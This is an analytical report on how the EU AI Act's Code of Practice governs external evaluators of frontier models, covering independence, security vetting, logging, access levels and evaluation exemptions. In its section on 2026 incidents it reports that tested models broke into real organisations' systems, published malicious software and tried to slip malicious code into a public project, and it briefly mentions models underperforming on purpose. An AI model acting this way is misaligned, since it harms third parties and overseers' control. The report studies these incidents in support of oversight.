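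The EU has stricter independence rules for experts who work for regulators. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support its enforcement. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) requires candidates to show independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they apply and throughout their term. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, for example when the developer's information is insufficient. Any independent experts the Commission appoints for this must meet the Act's criteria for the panel. A consultant to Google therefore could not test an OpenAI model for the Commission, but OpenAI could appoint the same consultant under the Code.

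The looser rule is defensible. Evaluators that rely on fees need several clients to avoid depending on one, and a ban on ties to any provider would rule out nearly all of them.

### Whether the developer can pay

An evaluator can accept money from the developer and still meet the definition, as long as it does not depend on that money. Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to give outside evaluators adequate resources, which Appendix 3.4 says include computing budgets and engineering support, so accepting these presumably does not make an evaluator ineligible. "Operational" dependence must also have limits, because no outside evaluator would qualify if the term covered relying on the developer for access to an unreleased model.

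How much a developer pays an evaluator, and on what terms, still matters. An evaluator can afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%. The Code gives no figure for this share, but EU law on the audit of listed companies, banks and insurers does (Regulation 537/2014). An audit firm that draws more than 15% of its fees from one such client for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The law also generally caps the auditor's fees for other services at 70% of its average audit fee. The AI Office could adopt similar thresholds, though evaluators might struggle to meet them at first because the field has so few customers.

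A fee that rises with a favourable result would give the developer influence over the conclusions, which the second part of the definition rules out. The AI Evaluator Forum makes the same point in its open letter on embedded evaluation. It objects to any payment or reward that depends on the findings, but not to payment itself.

Some evaluators refuse fees. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model, and used them mostly for data analysis. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. If donors pay for that time, Bak-Coleman's questions about donors apply.

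A developer can still limit what an unpaid evaluator publishes. For example, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

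These terms seem to fit the Code's definition, which protects the evaluator's conclusions and recommendations but does not mention the evidence published with them. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the organisation that did, so its ties matter more to them.

Embedded evaluation will make "operational" dependence harder to judge, because outside evaluators spend weeks among the developer's staff, using its systems. The AI Office is seeking expert advice on the practice through a workshop, announced in a European Commission *Call for participants*. Bak-Coleman traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the regulator, and the plant does not choose them.

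### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office has begun to address what the Code leaves open. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to discuss what organisations should have to show before developers engage them as evaluators under the Code. The discussion did not cover the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission itself appoints, so the stricter rule for them was not under review.

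The workshop took place online on 15 July. The AI Office had selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended. Applicants could be selected for either their experience in evaluating models with systemic risk or the quality of their work on AI governance. Some of the organisations that commented on the proposal would therefore probably be scored under it, which made them well informed about the practical difficulties but also gave them a stake in the outcome.

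The European Commission published the AI Office's report on the workshop on 21 October. According to its summary, the AI Office wants to develop and make public at least part of a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risk, and they should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

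"Influence" is broader than the Code's "dependence". A client that supplies a tenth of an evaluator's income may have some influence over it, even if the evaluator could survive without the money. The wording of a web page is weak evidence that the AI Office intends to go beyond the Code, but if it does, more paid evaluators will have to justify their claim to independence.

A score can also show degrees of independence. The Code requires "no" dependence, but in practice evaluators range from those that take nothing from developers to those that could not exist without one client. Participants asked for clarification of the scoring system and made suggestions about the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns, which the AI Office answered at the workshop and in the report.

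None of this binds developers, because the report gives only the AI Office's current views. But a developer would be rash to ignore them, since the AI Office assesses compliance with the Act and the Commission presents the scoring system in connection with that task. Signatories have also accepted that the Code must be read in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the scores became formal guidance, a developer that appointed a low-scoring evaluator would struggle to argue that the Code's wording allowed it.

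The scores would fall short of accreditation, since a developer could still appoint an evaluator that nobody had approved in advance. California went further in September 2026, when its governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. According to Johnson, the state also has to deal with evaluators' conflicts of interest.

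### The evaluators' own standard

The Code requires "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies but does not define the term. An evaluator might cite AEF-1 to show that its policy is suitable. The AI Evaluator Forum issued this standard and checklist for independent evaluations on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

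Bak-Coleman quotes the standard's main rules on independence. The company whose system is under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For most other ties, the standard relies on disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, as well as any shares a competitor holds in it. The checklist also covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

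Bak-Coleman tests these rules with a hypothetical case. A man founds an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. He gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave her. He fears that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

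His best objection concerns time. The checklist asks about simultaneous employment, so someone who left the developer last month, or who expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals ask about earlier ties as a matter of course, and the journal *PNAS* looks back 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three real cases:

- One member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
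- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and his recent employment did not appear in that report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its documentation for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

The METR case is less damaging than it first looks because METR apparently disclosed the job talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to. No question on the checklist required this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts can cover a pending job offer, a former employer or a sister's shares, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. A specific question about the past four years and current job talks would make an omission much harder to excuse, and adding it would take the Forum little effort.

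Neither AEF-1 nor the Code expressly prevents a developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates a competitor. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and was named by OpenAI as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Developers have a strong interest in rejecting such evaluators themselves, since no company wants a rival's affiliate reading its internal documents, but they have no such reason to object to an evaluator that is too close to their own company.

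The Forum's open letter of September 2026 partly meets this objection. It states that embedded evaluation organisations should not be owned or governed by "frontier AI companies", including competitors, and should have no other significant commercial business with them. But the letter covers only embedded evaluation, and a minority investment such as Anthropic's in Goodfire would not obviously breach it.

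Under the Code, a developer makes a new appointment for each full assessment that needs an outside evaluator. An evaluator writing one report therefore knows that the same company will choose again within months, and it may soften its language in the hope of future work, even if nobody asks it to. A better disclosure form would do little to change this. A developer could reduce the pressure by appointing evaluators for several years at a time, with no right to drop them over their findings. The Code allows such contracts but does not require them.

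Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his story, the father has invested in the company and his charity pays for the evaluation. The Code's definition doesn't cover such stakes either. Disclosure would help, since there are few donors and they could list their larger holdings, although some might stop giving instead.

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum directed him to AEF-1, and he replied to them in a second post on 3 December 2026. He has shown that an evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still have ties that many readers would want to know about. A developer that treated a completed checklist as proof of a "suitable" policy would be taking a risk.

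### Three candidates for one evaluation

Suppose a developer needs an outside evaluation of biological risk and three organisations apply. All the details are invented.

| | University group | Non-profit | Data company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four virologists and two computer scientists | Eight evaluation specialists and two biosecurity experts | Sixty biologists and a small evaluation team |
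| Record | Wrote a widely used test of laboratory problem-solving; has tested only models on public sale | Three years of testing unreleased models for biological risk | Writes biology material for training AI models; has evaluated two other developers' models |
| Money from the developer | None | €2 million of its €5 million yearly income | €200,000 for this evaluation and €10 million a year for training material, out of revenue of €400 million |
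| Protection for its conclusions | A university conflict-of-interest policy, no contract yet | A fixed fee, a contract and a conflict-of-interest policy | A fixed fee, a contract and a conflict-of-interest policy |

The non-profit and the data company clearly pass the expertise test. The university group also knows the field, and its published test is one of the indicative qualifications. But it has never handled an unreleased or helpful-only model, so whether it is "experienced" depends on how the developer reads the word. If its computer scientists can retrain a model and build the tools for a demanding test, the group should reasonably qualify, though a developer that preferred another evaluator could cite the text to argue that it doesn't.

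To count as independent, the university group only needs to sign a contract that protects its conclusions. The non-profit has a weaker case. It gets 40% of its income from the developer and would have to dismiss staff if that stopped, which is financial dependence in any ordinary sense. Its fixed fee and good contract do not change this, because they address control. It might argue that donors would replace the money, and that argument would have some force if it could show firm pledges.

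The data company gets about 2.5% of its revenue from the developer, so it does not depend on the developer financially. Yet it would be risking a contract worth €10 million a year for a €200,000 fee, and it would be testing abilities that its own material may have taught the model. EU audit law would not allow an auditor to have other business with a client worth fifty times the audit fee. Under the Code, the objection has to be that the company's conflict-of-interest policy is not "suitable", and a policy that ignored the larger contract could hardly be suitable.

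The AI Office's criteria, as the Commission summarises them, would be harder on the data company, because €10 million a year buys influence even if it does not create dependence. The non-profit would still score badly on financial independence but well on skill. The university group would score well on independence but less well on evaluation experience. If the AI Office added up the scores, the non-profit's experience could make up for its reliance on one client. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent that and be closer to the Code, which requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent.

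For an embedded evaluation, the Forum's letter would reverse the Code's result. It would exclude the data company because of its other business with the developer and could admit the non-profit, whose fee does not depend on its findings. The university group is independent enough under all three approaches, but it is the candidate a developer could most easily reject, by deciding that it lacks experience.

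## Security checks, vetting and confidentiality

The university group in that comparison could also lose the appointment over security. Its virologists may share laptops, and perhaps nobody in the group has ever signed a confidentiality agreement with a company. A developer can reasonably expect the group to fix both problems before it receives an unreleased model. The developer might also ask for background checks, a guarded room and a record of every prompt. The Code supports some of these demands much better than others.

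### What "appropriate" security means

An evaluator's internal and external security protocols must be "appropriate", but Samwald and colleagues do not define "internal" or "external". Presumably internal protocols cover how the evaluator's staff store and share material among themselves, and external ones cover its dealings with the developer and other outside parties, such as how it receives the keys to the model.

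The glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Many precautions are suitable, but a precaution is hard to call necessary if a less burdensome one gives the same protection. The definition also ties security to systemic risk rather than to the developer's commercial interests, which Appendix 3.5 covers with a separate confidentiality test. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model clearly mitigates systemic risk, but hiding a launch date from a rival does not, so a developer worried about the date should rely on the confidentiality test.

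The Code names no security certificate or standard for evaluators, although developers must describe in their Model Reports how far their own defences align with international standards or with guidance such as the RAND research institute's report on securing model weights. An evaluator without a certificate can therefore qualify by showing how it protects its accounts, devices and data, but it has no official benchmark to cite if a developer asks for more. If a developer insisted on ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a small group that only then began preparing for the audit would probably miss the release.

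The group could cite Measure 6.2, which lets a developer replace the security measures listed in the appendices with alternatives that achieve the same objective. A developer that does this for its own servers would find it hard to justify refusing a six-person laboratory the same flexibility.

Appendix 3.4 also requires developers, when deciding how much heightened access is adequate, to take into account the risks to the model's security and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The duty to implement security measures implies that the evaluation goes ahead with protection. A developer that cuts access without trying a safeguard has therefore followed only part of the rule, although it could read the duty to consider risks as permission to give less access whenever access is risky.

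The same rule covers the developer's own evaluation staff. If they use the helpful-only version from their desks, the developer needs a specific reason to make outside evaluators use it in a guarded room. One possible reason is that the company can discipline its employees and already monitors their computers.

### Protecting commercial secrets

The confidentiality test applies only if the evaluator needs access to commercial secrets. It nearly always applies before a release, because the model's existence, abilities and launch date are themselves secrets. Someone who tests a released model through an ordinary customer account may not need access to any secrets, and the developer then cannot use this test to justify demanding a confidentiality agreement.

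If a developer withheld everything confidential to avoid the issue, the evaluation would suffer. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) illustrates why this information matters with GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing looks impressive, but the training data may have contained many similar ones. An evaluator of biological risk has the same difficulty when a model solves a laboratory problem, because the model may have reasoned its way to the answer or remembered a published one.

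The duty covers only commercial secrets, such as a model's architecture. A finding that the model helped a novice grow a pathogen is not obviously a commercial secret, though the evaluator should withhold the exact instructions because they are dangerous. An agreement that let the developer approve the evaluator's conclusions would go beyond protecting commercial secrets and would breach the Code's definition of independence. After release, a separate rule limits how long the developer can delay publication.

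Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest measures from financial auditing, such as training in handling sensitive documents, data breach rehearsals, and non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits. They add that these measures should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. A time limit is especially useful to an evaluator, because information such as a launch date no longer needs to be secret once the model is on sale.

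Confidentiality agreements can also give evaluators more access. In 2026, METR agreed to investigate three security incidents at Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says it gave METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. Few companies would give that much access to an evaluator who had not promised confidentiality. But a developer can also draft terms that no serious evaluator would sign, and the failure to agree may help it claim that it could not appoint anyone.

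### Who needs a background check

Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", read or write access to unreleased model parameters. It also covers people who could reach the systems that control this access. The checks are meant to stop hostile people from taking a job to get the parameters. Anyone who copies the parameters has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

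Outside evaluators are not exempt from background checks. Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to give them adequate access "without prejudice to" the clause on those checks, which implies that an evaluator can be a contractor. The clause still applies after launch because "unreleased" describes the parameters, which may stay on the developer's servers even while millions of people use the model through a chat window. The security duties end when the developer publishes the parameters, and they do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

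A person who only sends prompts does not have read or write access to the parameters, because the model runs on the developer's server, which sends back text. To apply the clause to such a person, a developer would have to argue that the person "might reasonably obtain" the parameters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence for this. It cites research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, the likelihoods it assigns to possible next words. But these details are far from a copy of the model, and the developer can prevent outsiders from learning them by withholding log-probabilities or limiting the number of queries. The clause cannot reasonably justify vetting someone who only sends prompts and reads replies, particularly if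 paying customers do the same without a check.

A helpful-only version is a harder case because its user, who cannot read the parameters either, could misuse the model itself, for example to plan a cyberattack. The glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by people with access to "sensitive organisational resources", and a model that refuses nothing is surely such a resource. A developer could therefore justify some vetting as an "appropriate" security measure for heightened access under Appendix 3.4. The developer would have to show that the check was necessary, whereas the Code already lists the check for people who can reach the parameters.

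Even for them, the check is not strictly compulsory. Under Measure 6.2, the developer may use a different safeguard that protects the parameters equally well, but must justify it in the Model Report. A check on the evaluator adds less if the evaluator's programs run on a server that never displays or exports the parameters.

The Code also doesn't specify what a background check involves, and Appendix 4.4 doesn't require a government security clearance. Confirming someone's identity, employer and past jobs can take a few days, while a clearance can take months and often depends on nationality. An American developer that insisted on a US clearance could therefore exclude nearly every European evaluator.

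### Watching the evaluators

A developer can vet the evaluators who get access to a model, but vetting doesn't show what they do with it. The developer could find out by recording their prompts and the model's replies, but evaluators have good reasons to resist this.

Bucknall and colleagues formally define a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator might need training data that the owner wants to hide.

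Evaluators most want to keep their test questions confidential. If the questions enter the next model's training data, that model may answer them correctly without having the ability they measure. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows the test in detail can improve the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran.

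The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and that nobody has stolen the evaluator's login. A full record of the test shows both, but it also reveals the test questions, which the developer seldom needs to see.

Before release, Appendix 3.5 of the Code prohibits developers from undermining an outside evaluation by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluator's express permission. After release, Measure 3.5 lets developers access, store and analyse evaluators' results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. They may not train models on the inputs or outputs without express permission.

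The post-market route creates little conflict with security. The developer may look for signs that someone is using a helpful-only version to prepare an attack, because this is a way of mitigating systemic risk, but it is not allowed to pass the prompts to its product team.

The pre-market rule is stricter, and a literal reading would forbid some ordinary precautions. For example, a classifier, a small program that scans prompts for dangerous requests, "analyses" inputs even if it stores nothing. A developer might reply that the rule forbids only analysis that undermines the integrity of the evaluation, and that an automatic scan does not undermine it. The wording leaves some room for this reading, but it seems to treat unauthorised storage and analysis as harmful in themselves, and an evaluator cannot check what a scan retains.

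Much security monitoring avoids the problem because it doesn't record the model's inputs or outputs. The developer can record which account connected, when, from where and how many requests it made. These details would reveal a stolen login being used from an unexpected country at an unusual hour. Appendix 4.5 also calls for developers to install tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices. Such a tool could capture the test questions on a laptop the developer has lent to an evaluator, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what it records.

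The developer needs the evaluator's permission for anything more. It may ask, and many evaluators would agree to a record that the developer opens only after an incident. Evaluators should limit their permission to security, because Appendix 3.5 has no separate ban on training to protect them if they allow storage in general terms. If an evaluator refuses, the developer cannot fairly call it unqualified, since consent to logging is not one of the three tests. The developer might argue that logging is an appropriate security measure for heightened access, but this reading is unlikely when other safeguards are available, because it would let a general rule on security override a specific rule on test runs.

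The evaluator or a neutral third party could also do the monitoring, as Bucknall and colleagues propose. They note that some companies promise not to keep customers' data ("zero data retention"), but that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise or could verify it. They also acknowledge that keeping methods secret can limit what an evaluator finds. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more if it had known more about the method.

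### What has gone wrong

In summer 2026 several incidents showed that outside testing can harm people not involved in it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, supplied the environment for the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

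The same month, models tested by the UK AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

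A background check would not have prevented either incident, because nobody on either evaluator's staff meant harm. The incidents resulted from how people had set up the tests and what the models did with the freedom they had. Anthropic and the institute both acknowledge that better isolation and live monitoring would have helped.

A third case is closer to what vetting is meant to prevent. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used the firm's access to reach Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and then let colleagues in. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the worker used standard internet research tools. A contractor is not necessarily an evaluator. Even so, a curious employee with a clean record would pass most background checks, and tighter limits on what the contractor's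 account could access would probably have done more than vetting to prevent this.

Tlaie and Farrell reach a similar conclusion by listing threats instead of incidents. They describe twelve ways a remote evaluation could go wrong and rate each on two five-point scales, one for the capacity an attacker would need and one for how much the threat depends on intent. An access key accidentally posted online gets the lowest rating on both. Other scenarios involve an evaluator who stores login details carelessly or falls for a fake email. Only one, a rogue contractor, involves a malicious person inside the evaluation. The list is illustrative and gives no frequencies, but it suggests that a developer with limited time should check how an evaluator handles passwords before checking its staff for criminal records.

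The incidents also complicate the rule on logging. Anthropic discovered its three cases by reviewing 141,006 past runs, which it could do only because it had the transcripts. These runs may not count as independent evaluations under the Code, since Anthropic wrote the prompts and was using Irregular's environment for its own tests. But a developer that kept no record of an independent evaluation could not have done such a review. The UK institute detected its own incident through unusual network traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour, though the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. Evaluators can therefore detect such incidents themselves, but only if they monitor tests as they run.

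Anthropic has since made this a condition. Under practices announced in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to:

- running cyber evaluations in an isolated environment, by default with no internet access, and checking the isolation before each evaluation;
- having the model look for weaknesses in that environment first, under close supervision;
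- confirming that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways through;
- stating in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and ending any run that leaves the agreed scope.

These conditions are easier to defend than most. Each addresses something that went wrong, they apply only to cyber work, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. The evaluator also runs the monitor, so the developer does not need to see the test. The conditions are still expensive for a small group, and the ban on internet access could make some tests less realistic. To allow for this, Anthropic offers to work out with evaluators whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

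### What evaluators miss without deeper access

A developer can reduce many of these risks by giving evaluators only a chat window. However, evaluators may then miss dangerous abilities, and these omissions would not appear in published incident reports.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only read replies must ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A criminal who automates the question can ask that many times in an afternoon, so the risk is too high to ignore. An evaluator with the model's log-probabilities can calculate the probability of that answer in a single pass, but only if it has thought of the answer to check.

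Charnock and colleagues describe other losses. Fine-tuning, which is a little further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reach. Activations may help show that a model is underperforming on purpose. Ordinary prompting is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Much of the evidence for the methods that need the deepest access comes from models with public parameters, because as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried full access on a closed commercial model. The methods probably work on closed models too, but nobody had measured how much they would add.

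The paper sorts access into three levels, each including what the one before it allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, including chains of thought and a helpful-only version | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
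| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, and freer fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes, or when the release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They consider AL1 the minimum the Code allows and AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. They assume at least 20 business days of testing at all three levels, but the outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had only one week.

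The levels are useful vocabulary but a weaker guide to what the Code requires. Under the Code's definition, the chosen method must be suitable and necessary for the risk, so the three standards are not a ranking from which a developer can choose the lowest. The paper also warns that best practice may not be enough to comply. Appendix 3.4 names activations and gradients among the things that adequate access may include. A developer that refused them because the paper places full access to them beyond the state of the art would be relying on the paper's classification rather than the Code's text.

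The 2026 incidents also don't support keeping access shallow, because none of them arose from access to activations, gradients or parameters. The evaluation incidents involved models that could act on the open internet with some safeguards off, which can happen at AL1. Chat access with the filters removed can therefore need stricter containment than access to activations.

### How to give deep access safely

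A developer can give evaluators deep access without handing over a copy of the model. Under Measure 3.5, it can provide access after release through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another), on its own premises, or on hardware it supplies. Nothing prevents a developer from using the same methods before release.

With a controlled interface, the evaluator might ask the server to run a prompt and return the activations from one part of the model. The server does the calculation and returns only the permitted result, so the parameters stay on the server. The developer can limit each account to the access its work requires and have it expire when the evaluation ends. Appendix 4.3 also suggests limiting how much an interface can send out. A tight limit protects the parameters, but it may leave the evaluator with too few results to draw a conclusion. The developer also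 sees the whole test if it insists on approving every program before it runs, as one proposed system requires.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work in principle because the developer keeps full control of the model. They consider it infeasible for now because governments may treat foreign inspectors as intruders or spies, and no global body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear sites. This objection applies more to state inspections than to contracted evaluations, and Tlaie and Farrell accept that voluntary visits could happen. The drawback for evaluators is that they must run their secret tests on the developer's network. Travel could be another drawback, though Measure 3.5 mentions transport and requires free access, which suggests that the developer should pay for it.

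As a compromise, the developer can supply a locked laptop that connects only to the model, which lets the evaluator work from home without the risk of using an infected personal computer. Whoever configures the laptop can also record what the evaluator types, so the evaluator needs a clear agreement about logs.

Secure enclaves come closest to protecting both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. An enclave is an area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer loads the model's encrypted parameters, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test. The chip first proves to both which software it is running, then carries out the test and releases only the agreed result.

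The technology has lagged behind the idea. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the parameters, but wrote in March 2025 that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. The Code, published four months later, includes enclaves among the protections for parameters in use, so its drafters evidently expected some developers to have them. Two other methods, computing on encrypted data and proving a result mathematically without revealing the data behind it, were further from working on the largest models.

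All of these methods take the developer's staff time, which is scarce before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and following existing standards instead of negotiating every term afresh. A developer can also reuse a controlled interface for its next model, so limited staff time is a weaker excuse in later evaluations.

### One evaluator, three kinds of access

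Suppose the university group from the earlier comparison is appointed to test an unreleased model for biological risk. It tests the ordinary version first, then the helpful-only version, and then asks for the parameters. The table shows which conditions look proportionate at each stage. The Code contains no such scale, so the table is a judgement based on the Code's wording.

| Condition | Ordinary version through an API | Helpful-only version through an API | Parameters |
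|---|---|---|---|
| Account and device security | Named accounts and two-step login | Also dedicated devices and encrypted storage for dangerous replies | Only the developer's own machines |
| Confidentiality | Launch plans and unreleased results | Also ways around the safeguards | Also architecture and other technical secrets |
| Vetting | None beyond confirming who the users are | Identity, employer and work history | Full background check, or an equally effective safeguard |
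| Monitoring | Connection times and volumes | Also live monitoring by the group | Also tools that detect copying; test content only with permission |
| Place of work | Anywhere reasonably private | The group's own secure office | The developer's premises or an enclave |

For the ordinary version, the group mainly has to protect its logins and keep the launch confidential. A developer would gain little protection by asking for a security certificate or criminal records at this stage, because the same model will soon be on sale to the public.

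The helpful-only version justifies stricter security, since a stolen login could give a stranger detailed help with a pathogen. The developer could reasonably ask who each user is and cut off access when the work ends. It should be more careful about banning internet access, because the test may require the model to search the scientific literature, and a model that cannot do so may look less dangerous than it is. The group could give the model an offline library of papers, or allow it to connect only to a short list of journals.

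When the group asks for the parameters, the developer should first find out why. If the virologists want to see whether further training brings out hidden knowledge, they can submit their examples through a controlled interface without getting access to the parameters. The condition for the full background check then largely no longer applies. If the group wants to copy the parameters to the university's computers, the developer can properly refuse, because Appendix 4.2 requires it to track every copy and restrict physical access to the machines that store them. It would still have to give the group another way to run the test.

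The group may be unable to afford some of this. Dedicated laptops and encrypted storage for six people cost a few thousand euros, which a company that trains frontier models can pay far more easily than a laboratory with no budget for them. Appendix 3.4 already requires the developer to provide adequate engineering support and budgets for the evaluation. A developer that requires this equipment and could easily lend it has a poor reason to reject the group for not owning it.

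## How an evaluation can be refused, delayed or skipped

Even a fully qualified evaluator may not get to test a model, because the EU Code of Practice lets a signatory release one without an outside evaluation for a given risk in two cases. Either the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

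### Models that pose no greater risk

The first exemption depends on a comparison, which the developer makes separately for each systemic risk. It starts from a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions in Appendix 2.1:

- The model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has gone through the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
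- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model is similarly safe or safer if it then passes three tests in Appendix 2.2:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
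- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark (a quick standard test), allowing for a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

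The developer applies all these tests itself. It picks the reference model and the benchmarks, and it decides which gains are minor. It must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. It must also give the AI Office a justification, but no outsider has to confirm the comparison.

The exemption makes most sense for smaller models. If a company releases a flagship and then a cheaper model that does worse on every relevant test, it would learn little from having outside virologists test the second model too. Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, called the idea "a pretty broad ranging clause" in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* and listed it among the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier. A new flagship should rarely qualify for every risk, since companies build flagships to outperform the last one, but it may qualify for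 some. If it is much better at finding software flaws but no better at biology, the developer still needs outside hackers to test it but can skip the outside virologists.

Benchmarks can fail to show an increase in risk. If the reference model already answers 97% of a virology test correctly, a far more capable successor may also score 97% because the remaining questions are badly written. Such a test is hardly state of the art, so the developer shouldn't rely on it. Safeguards can also lower a score, since a model gets no marks for questions it refuses. But the developer must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which brings in the duty to draw out what the model can do, so a low score caused by refusals should not count.

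The comparison also covers only one version of each model at a time. If a company sells an ordinary version to the public and gives approved biologists one with fewer restrictions, comparing only the public versions shows nothing about the version the biologists use. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard releases and have covered trusted-access programmes like this less consistently.

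### Weak reference models

The reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody outside the company tested it, though such models are now so far behind that few new ones could score as low. A developer that fails to find an evaluator for its new flagship can also decide that the risks are acceptable anyway, submit its Model Report, and then use the flagship as the reference for later models. This second route is more troubling because one failed search could excuse several releases from outside testing. The developer should allow a wider safety margin in these comparisons because it knows less about the flagship than it might have learned from an outside test, but the Code does not specify how much wider.

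Small gains could also add up. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% on a test of laboratory skill. If the developer may compare each model with the one just before it, every gain looks minor, and the developer can skip outside testing for the last model although it is clearly better than the first.

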